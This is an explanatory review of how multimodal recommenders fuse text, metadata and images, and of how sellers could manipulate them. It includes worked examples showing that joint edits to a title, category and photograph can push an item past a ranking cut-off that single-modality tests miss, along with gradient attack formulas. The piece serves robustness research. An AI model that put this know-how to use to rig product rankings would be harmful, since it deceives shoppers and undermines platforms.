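# Multimodal encoders in recommender systems: how they combine text, metadata and images, and the attacks this allows

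## How listings become recommendations, and what an attacker can change

Shops, video platforms and news sites use recommender systems to choose which few items to show each user from a catalogue too large to browse. Older systems represented an item mainly by its ID number and the record of who had clicked on it or bought it. This works for popular items but fails for new ones, which have little or no such record. Newer systems therefore also use the item's content, which comes in several modalities: text, images and metadata (structured fields such as brand, category, price and tags). A multimodal encoder is a model that turns these modalities into a single embedding, a list of numbers that the system can compare with another list representing the user.

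A seller who could never fake ten thousand purchases can rewrite a title or replace a photograph in a minute, and if that changes the item's embedding, the recommendations may change too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that until recently most attacks and defences dealt with a single kind of data. Likewise, in a single-modality test of a recommender, the tester alters only the text, only the metadata or only the image, and records how far the item rises in the recommendations. How much the tester learns depends on how the system uses the unaltered parts.

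### From upload to recommendation

Suppose a small seller lists a canvas rucksack on a marketplace. Several parties write the data that the recommender will use. Practice varies between platforms, but the usual division looks like this:

| Data | Who writes it | How an attacker gets at it |
|---|---|---|
| Title, description, product photographs | Seller | Edits their own listing |
| Brand, price, tags, category | Seller, often from the platform's menus; the platform may correct them | Edits their own listing, within the menus |
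| Reviews and customers' photographs | Buyers | Controls or pays for user accounts |
| Clicks and purchases | Shoppers act, the platform logs | Runs fake accounts |
| Item number, stored embedding, search index | Platform | Needs a break-in, which is ordinary computer crime |

Attackers can also influence recommendations through reviews. *VENOMREC* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who leaves the seller's listing unchanged and posts reviews and pictures from a small share of user accounts. The platform then uses these posts as training data.

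An industrial design shows most clearly what happens after upload. In *Large Language Models Are Universal Recommendation Learners*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built URM at Alibaba and tested it on traffic logs from a live shopping service. One encoder turns the rucksack's text into an embedding and another does the same for its picture. Both encoders are frozen, meaning their weights stay fixed while the rest of the system trains, so the platform can compute these embeddings once and store them. A third embedding, for the item number, comes from user behaviour. Small neural layers bring the embeddings to the same length, the system adds them up and rescales the sum, and a further layer produces the final item embedding. An edit to the listing cannot take effect until the platform recomputes the stored text and image embeddings.

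To represent the shopper, a language model takes the sequence of items they recently clicked on and a plain-language instruction, and outputs several user embeddings at once. An item's score is its highest inner product with any of these embeddings (the sum of the products of matching entries). Scoring every product this way would take too much computation, because there can be tens or even hundreds of millions of candidates. URM therefore searches an HNSW index, a layered graph that links each embedding to its neighbours, so the number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the catalogue's size. This stage, called candidate retrieval, returns a shortlist. Jiang and colleagues evaluate shortlists of a thousand items.

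A slower model then ranks the shortlist. Jiang and colleagues mention one common type, which compares each candidate in detail with the items in the shopper's history. This second stage matters when reading attack results, because a change to the rucksack's embedding may get it onto a shortlist of a thousand but not onto the screen. Ranking can use signals that aren't in the embedding.

In the plain recommendation task, URM's retrieval with item-number embeddings alone found 17.0% of the items that users went on to choose. Content embeddings alone found 7.7%, and the two combined found 26.3%. At least for this catalogue, content is a weak guide by itself but helps considerably when added to item numbers. The rucksack has no purchase history yet, so its content probably matters more than these overall figures suggest.

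### Where the modalities meet

Fusion is the step at which the system combines information from text, metadata and images. Four arrangements cover most of the published designs:

- Separate encoders produce one embedding per modality, and a later layer adds, averages or weights them.
- One model receives everything together, usually a vision-language model (VLM), which is a language model that also takes images as input.
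- A captioning model converts the images to text, and a text encoder handles the result.
- The system renders the text and metadata as a picture, and a vision model handles that.

In *A Survey on Large Language Models in Multimodal Recommender Systems*, López-Ávila and Du (2025) also sort designs by when they combine the modalities. Early fusion joins the features before they enter the model, intermediate fusion joins them inside it, and late fusion combines the outputs or predictions of separate models. They add that this scheme fits systems built around a language model less well, because most of them integrate the modalities before the language model or alongside it. Each conversion also has a drawback. López-Ávila and Du point out that when a caption replaces the image, fine visual detail may be lost, and everything downstream depends on the quality of the caption.

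*A Technique to Model Product Information and User Reviews (MPIUR)* (2026) is a recent example of separate encoders. It uses two frozen, publicly available encoders, ResNet50 for images and MiniLM for text, and trains only the layers that project their outputs into a shared space. The system then computes an image weight and a text weight for each item, which sum to 1. For example, it might give more weight to the image for a dress and to the text for a phone cable.

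### A worked example in two dimensions

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show how fusion affects an attack. In this example, the rucksack's text vector is (0.8, 0.6), its image vector is (0, 1) and the user's vector is (1, 0). The system averages the text and image vectors, rescales the average to length 1 and takes its inner product with the user's vector.

The average is (0.4, 0.8). Its length is about 0.894, so the rescaled vector is (0.447, 0.894) and the score is 0.447. If an attacker rewrites the text so that its vector equals the user's, (1, 0), the average becomes (0.5, 0.5) and the score rises to 0.707. The unaltered image still holds the score down, and the score reaches 1 only when the image vector also moves to (1, 0). The table adds the case in which the attacker changes only the image, and a column for a simpler late-fusion design that scores text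 and image separately and averages the two scores.

| What the attacker moves to (1, 0) | Score of the fused vector | Average of separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.447 | 0.4 |
| Text only | 0.707 | 0.5 |
| Image only | 0.949 | 0.9 |
| Text and image | 1 | 1 |

In the right-hand column, the gains of 0.1 from the text and 0.5 from the image add up to the joint gain of 0.6. A tester who has measured each modality alone can therefore calculate the joint score without running a joint test. This doesn't work for the fused vector, where the separate gains of 0.260 and 0.502 add up to 0.762 but the joint gain is only 0.553.

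Joint attacks, which alter two or more modalities of the same item, can still achieve more than the sum of their parts, because users see only the items that score above a cut-off. If an item needs a score of 0.96 to enter this user's list, changing only the text or only the image fails, but changing both succeeds. Testing each modality separately would show no exposure.

The example also depends on the equal weights. With weights of 0.8 for the text and 0.2 for the image, altering the text alone raises the score from 0.685 to 0.970, past the same cut-off. In a design like the one in *MPIUR*, the weights come from the item's content, so editing the text could also change how much the text counts. An attacker who could choose any text vector could use (0.6, −0.8), which cancels most of the image vector and raises the equally weighted score to 0.949. It is unclear whether any plausible product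 description has such a vector.

Guan and colleagues describe the unaltered modality as a "semantic anchor" that keeps the fused result close to where it would be without the attack. According to NIST, some papers find that multimodal models resist attacks, while others find them vulnerable when an attacker alters all modalities at once. Several of the studies examined later find joint attacks stronger than single-modality ones.

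### When the attack happens, and what the attacker knows

A promotion attack is an attempt to make a recommender system show a chosen item to more users or rank it higher. In NIST's scheme, it is an integrity violation, meaning the system keeps running but produces what the attacker wants. Attacks that disrupt the service or extract private data fall into other categories.

Promotion attacks divide by timing into evasion attacks, which manipulate the input to a trained model, and poisoning attacks, which manipulate the data a model trains on. *CheatAgent* (2025), a study of attacks on recommenders built from language models, makes the same distinction. The seller who swaps the rucksack's photograph on a running platform is carrying out an evasion attack. Poisoning has the longer history in this field. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) traces it back to simple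 schemes that used fabricated ratings and needed little knowledge of the data. A content edit can be both kinds of attack, because the swapped photograph becomes training data if the platform later retrains on its current catalogue.

The other main assumption is how much the attacker knows about the system, and published numbers mean little without it. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, they know almost nothing and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. In a grey-box attack, they know part of the system, for instance which encoder a platform uses but not how the platform trained the layers on top.

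*A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024) treats both white-box and grey-box attacks as unrealistic in practice, because platforms guard their internals. Guan and colleagues, however, call their own grey-box setting realistic. Their attacker cannot see the platform's parameters but knows the public models it builds on, such as CLIP, which places matching images and captions close together, and the text model T5. For multimodal systems, I think Guan and colleagues have the stronger argument wherever a platform uses a frozen off-the-shelf encoder, since the attacker can download the same model.

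The argument is weaker for a system like URM, because Alibaba used its own CLIP-style training to produce the content embeddings for the industrial catalogue.

An attacker without access to the target can develop an attack on a surrogate model they can inspect and hope that it also works on the target. NIST calls this transferability and cites research that ties it to how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is. White-box experiments, which assume full access to the target, are still useful because they show the worst case. Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) assume full access in *Band Together* because they want to train a recommender that withstands the strongest attacker.

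### Budgets and gradient attacks

An attacker who could make unlimited changes could easily promote the rucksack by replacing its listing with a copy of a bestseller's. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, a limit on how far the attacker may change an input. For images, the budget usually caps the change to each pixel or the overall size of the change. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, so researchers limit the number of words that change and require the sentence to stay fluent and keep its meaning. In poisoning studies, they also cap the share of accounts or data that the attacker controls.

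Xian and colleagues alter embeddings directly, changing each by up to 10% of its length. This makes experiments fast and exact, but no seller can upload an embedding. An attacker would still have to find a photograph or description that produces the altered numbers. NIST describes the same problem in computer security, where attacks on a program's numerical features often correspond to no working program.

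To use the budget well, an attacker with access to the model computes a gradient, which tells them how the objective responds to a small change in each number of the input. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) takes one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x))$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $J$ is whatever the attacker wants to increase, and $\epsilon$ is the budget. Every entry of the input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that helps. Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps of size $\eta$:

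$$x_{r+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(x_r + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_r))\right)$$

The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves the input back to within $\epsilon$ of the original whenever a step takes it further away. Because PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, it can follow a curved path, whereas FGSM moves in one straight line. Xian and colleagues run PGD for ten steps, each one-eighth of the budget. Their budget limits the overall length of the perturbation, and in that case the attacker can scale the gradient itself to the permitted length instead of taking its sign.

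For $J$ they choose a smooth stand-in for getting onto the list. For each user, they subtract the score of the item in place $K$, the last one the user would see, from the target item's score. They pass the difference through a sigmoid (a curve that runs from 0 to 1) and average over users. Lifting the target over the cut-off for one user therefore raises $J$ much more than pushing it even higher for a user where it is already far above the cut-off.

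For the rucksack, a budget of 10% gives a step of length 0.1 for each vector, and the fused score can serve as $J$. One scaled gradient step on the text raises the score from 0.447 to 0.496. The same step on the image raises it by the same amount, and both together raise it to 0.544. The gains nearly add up because small changes to a smooth function are approximately additive. The discrepancies in the earlier table were large because the moves were large. Even so, only the joint attack would again exceed a cut-off of 0.52.

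### Counting exposure and counting quality

Attack studies need one kind of measurement for the promoted item and another for the recommendations as a whole. The names of these measurements overlap, which is confusing.

For the promoted item, the usual figure is the exposure rate, ER@K: the share of test users whose top $K$ recommendations include the target. If 30 of 1,000 users see the rucksack among their first 20 items, ER@20 is 3%. Xian and colleagues compute the same fraction under the name Hit@K:

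$$\mathrm{Hit}_i@K = \frac{\text{users with item } i \text{ in their top } K}{\text{all users}}$$

*Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) calls this measure the hit ratio and counts only normal users, not the attacker's fake ones. *Poisoning Deep Learning Based Recommender Model in Federated Learning Scenarios* (2022) divides by the number of users who have not yet interacted with the item. If 200 of the 1,000 users already own the rucksack, the same 30 sightings are divided by the other 800, which gives 3.75%.

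Recommendation quality concerns the items that users really chose, which the experimenter hides from the system beforehand. Recall@K is the fraction of those hidden items that the system recovers. With $P$ for the $K$ recommended items and $G$ for the hidden ones:

$$\mathrm{Recall}@K = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|G|}$$

When each user has one hidden item, Recall@K is 1 or 0 per user, and its average is the share of users whose hidden item appears in the top K. Many papers call both this share and the attacker's exposure measure HR@K, or the hit rate, so a "hit" may mean success for the attacker in one table and for the recommender in another. Guan and colleagues distinguish the two by writing ER for exposure and HR for quality.

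NDCG@K (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also rewards a high position. With a single hidden item at rank $r$, a user contributes

$$\mathrm{NDCG}@K = \frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)} \quad \text{if } r \le K, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

A hidden item scores 1 if it is ranked first, 0.63 if second and 0.29 if tenth. With several hidden items, the experimenter adds up their scores and divides by the highest total any ordering could give.

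Measuring an attack's effect requires the target item's exposure both before and after it. *AlignPoison* (2026) subtracts the clean model's exposure rate from the poisoned model's, holding the target item, the user histories and $K$ fixed. Xian and colleagues also report relative gain, the increase divided by the starting rate, which can mislead for obscure products. An item that rises from 0.02% of users to 0.2% shows a gain of 900% but reaches fewer than two additional users in a thousand. Quality scores such as Recall and NDCG can instead hide a large effect, because a promoted item takes up only one place in a list of 20. A platform that monitors only these scores may not notice an attack even when a single product reaches most of its users.

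## One language model that reads images and metadata together: TGQ-Former

TGQ-Former, which researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese online retailer JD.com published in 2026, uses an item's brand, category and title to select which parts of its photograph to pass to a language model. The language model then combines those parts with the same metadata. An attacker who edits the metadata could therefore change what the system takes from the photograph without altering the photograph. In the rucksack example, rewriting the title changed only the text vector, because a separate encoder produced the image vector.

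### Two encoders joined at the end

Meta, by contrast, runs a large system that uses late fusion. *Optimizing Recall or Relevance?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its model, MTMH, which does item-to-item retrieval. The model starts from an item the user has already engaged with, called the trigger, and looks for others to show next. A promotion attack on such a system would try to move the target item close to popular triggers.

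MTMH's content encoder has an image half with 632 million parameters and a text half with 550 million. Each half outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers, and a small neural network combines the two into one vector of 128. Zhang and colleagues train the encoder by contrastive learning, which pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. Each matching pair consists of an item's content and a concept that describes it. The concepts come from users' hashtags, search queries or the output of a multimodal language model.

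The image half never receives the text, so a false title doesn't change its 1,024 numbers. The title can still change how those numbers affect the final 128, because the joining network isn't a plain average and may respond differently to the same image numbers when the text numbers differ.

The platform doesn't serve these 128 numbers to users. When Zhang and colleagues tried retrieving items with content embeddings alone, they recovered less than 1% of the items that users later engaged with, against 16.3% for a model trained on behaviour. The content embeddings were much better at staying on topic, with 37.5% of retrieved items matching the trigger's topic against 22.4%. MTMH therefore uses the content encoder as a teacher for the retrieval model:

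$$L = L_e + w_r \sum D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$$

The first term, $L_e$, rewards the retrieval model for placing two items close together when the same users engaged with both. The second term compares two probability distributions over candidate items. $Q$ is derived from the content encoder's similarities, and $P$ is the retrieval model's own distribution. The divergence $D_{KL}$ between them is zero when they are identical. The weight $w_r$ is normally 0.5. Setting it to zero reduced fine-grained topic matches by about 20% and recall by 3%, while raising it to 5 increased topic matches by 13% but lowered recall by 7%.

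Meta deployed MTMH on an unnamed platform with billions of users. In a seven-day trial, time spent rose by 0.22% and the share of content less than 48 hours old by 0.25%.

For an attacker, the teacher arrangement matters more than the size of the encoders. The retrieval model takes only item IDs and numerical features as input, so a new title can't affect the served embedding until the system trains on it. An edit that would be an evasion attack on Alibaba's URM can therefore only work as poisoning here. Hashtags are another possible route, since users write them and the content encoder learns from them. Zhang and colleagues ran no attacks, and it is unclear how many false hashtags an attack would need.

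### How TGQ-Former builds an item embedding

Many merchants' photographs have price tags, coupons and slogans laid over the product, so an image encoder can produce similar representations for two unrelated products from the same sale. In *Text-Guided Visual Representation Learning for Robust Multimodal E-Commerce Recommendation*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to fix this by using the metadata, which they regard as more reliable, to guide how the model reads the image.

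A frozen CLIP image encoder divides the photograph of the rucksack into small square patches and outputs a vector for each patch and one for the whole image. A frozen CLIP text encoder does the same for the words of the brand, the three levels of category and the title. A further layer compresses every five text tokens (words or pieces of words) into one vector. The system cuts titles off at 50 tokens, and a text of that length gives ten vectors. These vectors are the metadata-anchored queries. The system adds three exploratory queries, which it learns during training and keeps the same for every item.

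The queries then go through a connector, a six-layer network that sits between the image encoder and the language model. Its central operation is cross-attention, in which each query takes a weighted average of the patches. In simplified form:

$$\text{output}(q) = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_j}}{\sum_l e^{q \cdot k_l}}$$

Here $k_j$ is the vector for patch $j$ that is compared with the query $q$, and $v_j$ is the information taken from that patch. A patch that matches the query well gets a large weight $a_j$. A query made from the word "rucksack" should therefore put most of its weight on the canvas and little on a red discount badge. The exploratory queries are meant to pick up details that the metadata omits, such as the shape of a buckle.

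Next, two gates scale the results, one for the metadata-anchored stream and one for the exploratory stream. Each gate is a small network $\mathcal{G}$ with its own inputs $u$, and it multiplies every entry of its stream's vectors $E$ by a factor between 0 and 2:

$$\tilde{E} = E \odot (1 + \beta), \qquad \beta = 2\sigma(\mathcal{G}(u)) - 1$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The gate for the metadata-anchored stream receives the whole-image vector, the title vector, the cosine similarity between those two, and the average of each stream. The exploratory gate receives only the whole-image vector and the average of its own stream. Guo and colleagues want the first gate to strengthen the metadata-anchored stream when title and image agree and weaken it when they don't. The formula doesn't guarantee this, so the network has to learn it from the training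 data.

Finally, the system writes a prompt with a placeholder for the image, then the brand, category and title, then a request for a single embedding. It replaces the placeholder with the gated vectors and runs the language model. A linear layer turns the model's internal state at the last position into the item's embedding, a list of 256 numbers. A language model of this type computes each position only from earlier ones, so the image positions, which come before the metadata, would contain nothing from it if the connector hadn't already put it there.

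Training pulls together the embeddings of items that shoppers tend to buy together. It also penalises the two streams for carrying the same information:

$$L = L_{rec} + \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} C_{kk}^2$$

$L_{rec}$ is the contrastive retrieval loss, $d$ is the number of entries in each vector, and $C_{kk}$ is the correlation between entry $k$ of one stream's average and entry $k$ of the other's.

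### Accuracy, ablations and noisy images

Guo and colleagues trained the model on 3.5 million item pairs from a year of add-to-cart records at JD.com. For each of 67,341 test pairs, the model had to find the second item among all 134,682 test items. The second item ranked in the top 100 for 69.13% of pairs with TGQ-Former, compared with 65.19% with the rival connector from NoteLLM-2 in the same pipeline.

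That is a relative gain of 6.04%. The abstract presents it as an average, but it comes from one of the three language models they tried, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. With the other two, the hit rate rose only from 62.92% to 63.20% and from 64.19% to 64.57%. The authors suggest that a model trained to produce embeddings suits the task better. This can't be the whole explanation, because a plain linear connector scores about 62% with all three.

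Their ablation adds the components one at a time, using the language model with the large gain:

| Version | Hit rate in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Exploratory queries only | 65.19% |
| Metadata-anchored queries only | 67.45% |
| Both kinds of query | 68.11% |
| Both, with gates | 68.90% |
| Both, with gates and the redundancy penalty | 69.13% |

Replacing the exploratory queries with metadata-anchored ones accounts for 2.26 points of the 3.94-point gain. The most useful component is therefore the one that gives the metadata its influence over the image. Simply cropping the edges of the photographs, where many badges and banners sit, gained less than a tenth of a point.

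Because JD.com's data can't be released, the researchers also ran a test that others can repeat, using public clothing listings from Amazon. Most of those photographs are clean, so the researchers pasted in sale badges, banners and backgrounds from other pictures to imitate cluttered listings. In the heaviest setting, a photograph had an 80% chance of getting a new background and a 90% chance of getting up to five overlays. TGQ-Former's hit rate in the top 50 fell from 69.46% to 68.33%, while NoteLLM-2's fell from 69.41% to 67.55%.

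Guidance from metadata helps with clutter, but the advantage is under one point and disappears on clean images. The clutter was also random, whereas an attacker would choose the overlay that helps most. Both systems lost less than two points when most photographs were badly cluttered, which suggests that both rely mostly on the text in this dataset. Guo and colleagues report no test with wrong metadata and no deployment.

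### Molar and NoteLLM-2

*Molar* (Luo, Qin and colleagues, 2024) relies more on a single model, a vision-language model with two billion parameters. This model receives the item's text and picture, followed by a special marker, and its internal state at that marker becomes the item's embedding. A second model turns the embeddings of a user's past items into a user embedding, and training aligns this with the user embedding from a conventional recommender based on item IDs.

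The model receives structured metadata in one of its three fine-tuning tasks, where it writes a detailed description from a title and fields such as price, material, size and colour. The other two tasks are describing a picture and predicting the next item a user will choose. On PixelRec, a dataset built around images, Recall@20 was 5.39% with all three tasks, 5.28% without the metadata task, 5.12% without the picture task and 4.95% without the prediction task.

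These figures show how much the model learned from each exercise, not how much the price field in a listing influences it. Training the model to expand a material or colour into a full description might even make a false value more influential, because the model has learned to infer other properties from it, but Luo and colleagues didn't test this.

NoteLLM-2 is in use at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform where the items are "notes", user posts with a picture, a title, topics and body text. In *NoteLLM-2*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first connected a language model to an image encoder and trained the combination on pairs of notes that users read together. The combined model made little use of the pictures. They weighted its attention by the gradients of the training loss and found that little information passed directly from the image to the final embedding in the early layers.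 The image mainly helped the model pick out important words.

They made two changes. The new prompt asks the model to compress the image into one word before it reads the text, then to compress the text into another. Because the first word comes before the text, its vector contains only image information, and the model trains on both. The second change is a late-fusion step that mixes the encoder's original image vector $v$ back into the language model's output $n$:

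$$\hat{n} = z \odot v + (1 - z) \odot n, \qquad z = \sigma(W[v, n] + b)$$

The mixing weights $z$ depend on both vectors, through the learned values $W$ and $b$. With a small image encoder, the two changes together raised the share of related notes found in the top 100 from 71.94% to 74.62% overall, and from 44.77% to 54.87% for notes with little text. With a much larger image encoder, they barely raised the overall share.

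When a user publishes a note, the platform immediately computes its embedding and adds it to the search index. In a week-long trial on 10% of traffic, clicks during a note's first thousand exposures rose by 6.35% and interactions in its first 24 hours by 8.08%. The comparison system used the same language model with an earlier training method, which used only text in the offline tests. An attacker can influence retrieval much faster with NoteLLM-2 than with MTMH, because a new post's content affects retrieval before anyone has clicked on it.

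### How much images and text contribute

Zhang and colleagues at Xiaohongshu also took models trained on both modalities and tested them on only one. The table shows the share of related notes in the top 100, before the two changes described above. Short notes have fewer than 50 tokens of text.

| Model | Image only | Text only | Both | Short notes, text only | Short notes, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
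| Own language model, small image encoder | 0.60% | 71.49% | 71.94% | 43.80% | 44.77% |
| Qwen-Chat, large image encoder | 18.32% | 70.63% | 77.63% | 39.94% | 57.45% |
| BLIP-2 | 24.72% | 56.85% | 68.38% | 32.85% | 52.97% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 24.67% | 71.44% | 78.53% | 42.55% | 60.41% |

The first two are combinations the team built itself, while BLIP-2 and Qwen-VL-Chat were already trained on large collections of images with text. Text contributes more than images in every case, but the margin varies widely. For short notes, adding the image raises Qwen-VL-Chat's result by almost 18 points but barely changes the result of the model in the first row.

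An image-only robustness test on that first model would probably show little effect, because the model hardly uses images. The result could be different after the team's fix, which makes the model use them more. But the contribution of ordinary images is only a rough guide to what an attacker can achieve, because an image designed to move the embedding may still do so even if images help little on ordinary posts.

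The relative value of images and text also varies by dataset. On PixelRec, Luo and colleagues measured an NDCG@50 of 0.0292 with images only, 0.0296 with text only and 0.0313 with both, so neither modality clearly dominates.

A more basic question is whether recommenders use the content at all or only benefit from the extra parameters that come with it. In *Do Recommender Systems Really Leverage Multimodal Content?*, Pomo, Attimonelli and colleagues (2025) tested this by replacing image features with random noise of the same length in four multimodal recommenders, using Amazon datasets of baby, pet and clothing products. Three of the recommenders, VBPR, LATTICE and FREEDOM, did clearly better with real features on all three datasets. The fourth, BM3, did about as well with noise as with real features on pet products and clothing.

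The experiment shows that BM3 can learn without meaningful images. Each item keeps its own noise vector, which the model may use as a second ID number. The experiment doesn't test what happens when someone alters the image features of a model trained on real ones, so it doesn't show that BM3 is safe from image attacks.

VBPR adds image features to a simpler method, BPR-MF, so comparing the two gives a rough estimate of how much the added features contribute. On baby products, Pomo and colleagues measured a Recall@20 of 7.03% for BPR-MF, 7.40% for VBPR with images and 7.55% with images and text. On clothing, the figures were 3.57%, 3.91% and 3.94%. Text may have added little because it largely repeats the information in the images, but they never tested text without images. For BM3, adding text to the images lowered recall on pet products from 9.93% to 9.51%.

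The features that ranked best overall came from vision-language models. Pomo and colleagues call these features multimodal, but the models received only the product image and a fixed request for five keywords, so a seller's title or brand field did not affect the features.

### When a false field changes how the image is read

None of these studies measures an attack through brand, category, price, tags or alt text (the written description a web page attaches to an image). Any claim about how a false field would affect TGQ-Former is therefore an inference from its design.

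The title enters the model through the prompt, the metadata-anchored queries and the gate. The brand and category enter through the first two. Price, tags and alt text aren't in the prompt, so they have no direct effect. The exploratory queries aren't fully independent of the metadata, because all the queries exchange information inside the connector, so a false brand could reach them too.

A variant of the rucksack example shows why this matters for testing. Suppose the attacker wants the rucksack to appear beside a popular laptop sleeve whose vector is (1, 0). The rucksack's text vector is (0.8, 0.6), and every patch of its photograph has the vector (0, 1). The attacker can add a laptop with the vector (1, 0) to the photograph, or file the rucksack under laptop accessories, which changes its text vector to (1, 0).

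With the correct category, the query's match score is 2 for the bag and 0 for the laptop. The attention formula turns these scores into weights of 88% and 12%. If the model reads the image according to the category, the false category reverses the weights. As before, the system averages the text and image vectors and rescales the result.

| What the attacker changes | Score if the image reading is fixed | Score if it follows the category |
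|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.447 | 0.447 |
| Adds a laptop to the photograph | 0.527 | 0.527 |
| Uses the false category | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Both | 0.786 | 0.998 |

Single-modality tests give identical results for the two designs. When the model reads the image the same way for every category, the joint gain of 0.339 is almost exactly the sum of the separate gains. When the reading depends on the category, the joint gain is 0.551, because the false category directs attention to the laptop, which has an effect only if the image contains one. These numbers are invented, and the effect in a trained TGQ-Former could be much smaller, because the model may have learned to focus on the main product whatever the category field contains.

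The gate could similarly resist a change to the title or the photograph alone but fail against a joint change to both. If it works as Guo and colleagues intend, a false title with an accurate photograph lowers the agreement between the two, and the gate weakens the metadata-anchored stream. Altering the photograph to match the false title would keep the agreement high. The gate is also a poor check on brand and category, because the agreement score compares the image only with the title.

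How much of this a seller could exploit depends on who controls the fields. Guo and colleagues describe the category titles as manually curated and the images as uploaded by merchants, so it is reasonable to trust the category titles more. If the platform assigns categories itself, the title becomes a seller's main way to manipulate the model. Where sellers choose their own category, they can change the anchor as easily as the photograph.

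A platform with access to the model can measure the two routes separately. It can change the category in the prompt alone, the queries alone, and then both, and repeat all three tests with an altered photograph. If changing the queries alone hardly changes the embedding, even with the altered photograph, metadata guidance adds little to the risk for that catalogue.

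## Images turned into captions and items turned into codes: VLM4Rec and semantic IDs

VLM4Rec, a system from the University of Southern California, replaces each product photograph with a written caption and recommends items by comparing the captions. TGQ-Former and Molar pass image vectors to a language model, so a visual detail can influence the embedding even if no text describes it, whereas in VLM4Rec a detail matters only if it changes the caption. Many newer recommenders do a similar conversion at a later stage, turning an item's embedding into a semantic ID, a short sequence of discrete codes that identifies the item. Because words and codes are both discrete, a small edit to a listing may have no effect or may replace one word or code with another.

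### How VLM4Rec recommends from captions

*VLM4Rec* (Valencia, Barlas and colleagues, 2026) uses LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a VLM, to describe the colour, style, material and likely occasions of the item in each photograph. Sentence-BERT, a text encoder trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together, turns each description into an embedding of 384 numbers. The system averages the embeddings of up to ten of the user's recent items and ranks the other items by their cosine similarity to that average. Both models are frozen, and the matching step has no parameters to train. The researchers kept this step simple so that any difference in results would come from the item embeddings.

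The VLM4Rec experiments used Amazon data on clothing, shoes and jewellery, with 23,318 users and 38,493 items. Only 4,708 images, 12.2% of the catalogue, were captioned because of the computation required, and this took about eight hours. The main comparison covers 2,914 users with captioned items in both their training and validation data. The table shows Recall@10 with either the product's title or the generated caption as the text.

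| Item embedding | Title | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 22.8% | 35.4% |
| Text and image, combined by attention | 23.5% | 31.0% |
| Text and image, joined end to end | 18.9% | 28.3% |
| Text and image, averaged | 18.0% | 28.1% |
| Text and image, combined by SMORE | 18.8% | 27.3% |

CLIP image embeddings alone reached 10.5%. Captions outperformed titles in every row, and adding the image embedding to the caption worsened the results. Valencia and colleagues suggest that the caption already contains most of the useful visual information, so the image embedding mainly adds noise.

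The table makes the size of the gain look more certain than it is. The researchers encoded the titles with BERT and the captions with Sentence-BERT, which is better suited to cosine comparisons, so part of the gain may come from the encoder. Encoding the titles with Sentence-BERT too would have settled this, but the paper reports no such test. The paper also says that all methods used the same users, but a chart of the results lists 4,044 users for the title baseline and 2,914 for the caption system. The experiments use one dataset, although the abstract mentions several. On the full catalogue, plain titles did best among the seven methods the researchers could run.

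### What a caption leaves out and what it adds

Captions tend to omit background clutter, lighting and packaging, which Valencia and colleagues count as an advantage. This should also make some attacks harder, because a backdrop that shifts a CLIP embedding has no effect here unless it changes the caption. But captions can lose fine detail, as López-Ávila and Du warned, so two rucksacks that shoppers would easily tell apart could get nearly the same description.

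The captioning model can also add information that the photograph doesn't establish. In one of the paper's examples, it describes a scarf as cashmere. Cashmere and acrylic can look alike in a photograph, and a prompt that asks about material encourages the model to name one. If the answer is wrong, Sentence-BERT still encodes the word "cashmere", and the embedding doesn't show whether the word came from the seller's specification or a guess about an image, or how confident the model was. The error also affects anyone who bought the scarf, because its embedding is averaged into theirs. The researchers didn't measure how often captions were wrong.

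An attacker could try to cause such an error, for example by photographing the canvas rucksack among evening wear so that the caption mentions formal occasions. Words printed in the photograph might also end up in the caption. In VLM4Rec as published, the title isn't part of the item embedding, so an image-only test covers all the content a seller can use. A text-only test that edits the title would find no effect, even though the system recommends entirely from text.

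If a platform instead encodes the title and caption together, which would be a natural extension, an altered photograph could back up a false title through the caption, as it could through TGQ-Former's gate. Testers have to generate new captions after altering the images, or they will miss this.

### From an embedding to a sequence of codes

*What Makes a Good Semantic ID for Generative Recommendation?* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traces semantic IDs in recommendation to TIGER, a generative recommender. TIGER takes the codes of the items in a user's history and predicts the next item's codes one at a time, much as a language model predicts words. Similar items can share their first codes, which lets the model apply what it has learned about one item to another. According to *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), Google, Kuaishou and Meta have also used semantic IDs outside generative systems,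 as input features for ranking models, where they helped with new items.

The codes can come from any embedding. *LLM Biases* (2026) describes a system that combines text, images, metadata and purchase records into embeddings, then converts them into codes, although *UniGRec* (2026) notes that the usual input is text.

The usual conversion method is residual quantisation. The system has a codebook for each position in the ID, which is a numbered list of vectors called codewords. It finds the codeword closest to the embedding, writes down its number, subtracts it, and repeats the process on what is left:

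$$c_\ell = \arg\min_k \|r_\ell - e_{\ell,k}\|, \qquad r_{\ell+1} = r_\ell - e_{\ell,c_\ell}$$

Here $r_1$ is the embedding, $e_{\ell,k}$ is codeword $k$ in codebook $\ell$, and $c_\ell$ is the resulting code. The first code gives a coarse position and later ones refine it. In the common version, RQ-VAE, a small neural network first compresses the embedding. Training adjusts this network and the codebooks so that a decoder can rebuild the original embedding from the chosen codewords. RQ-KMeans, a simpler alternative, finds the codewords by clustering.

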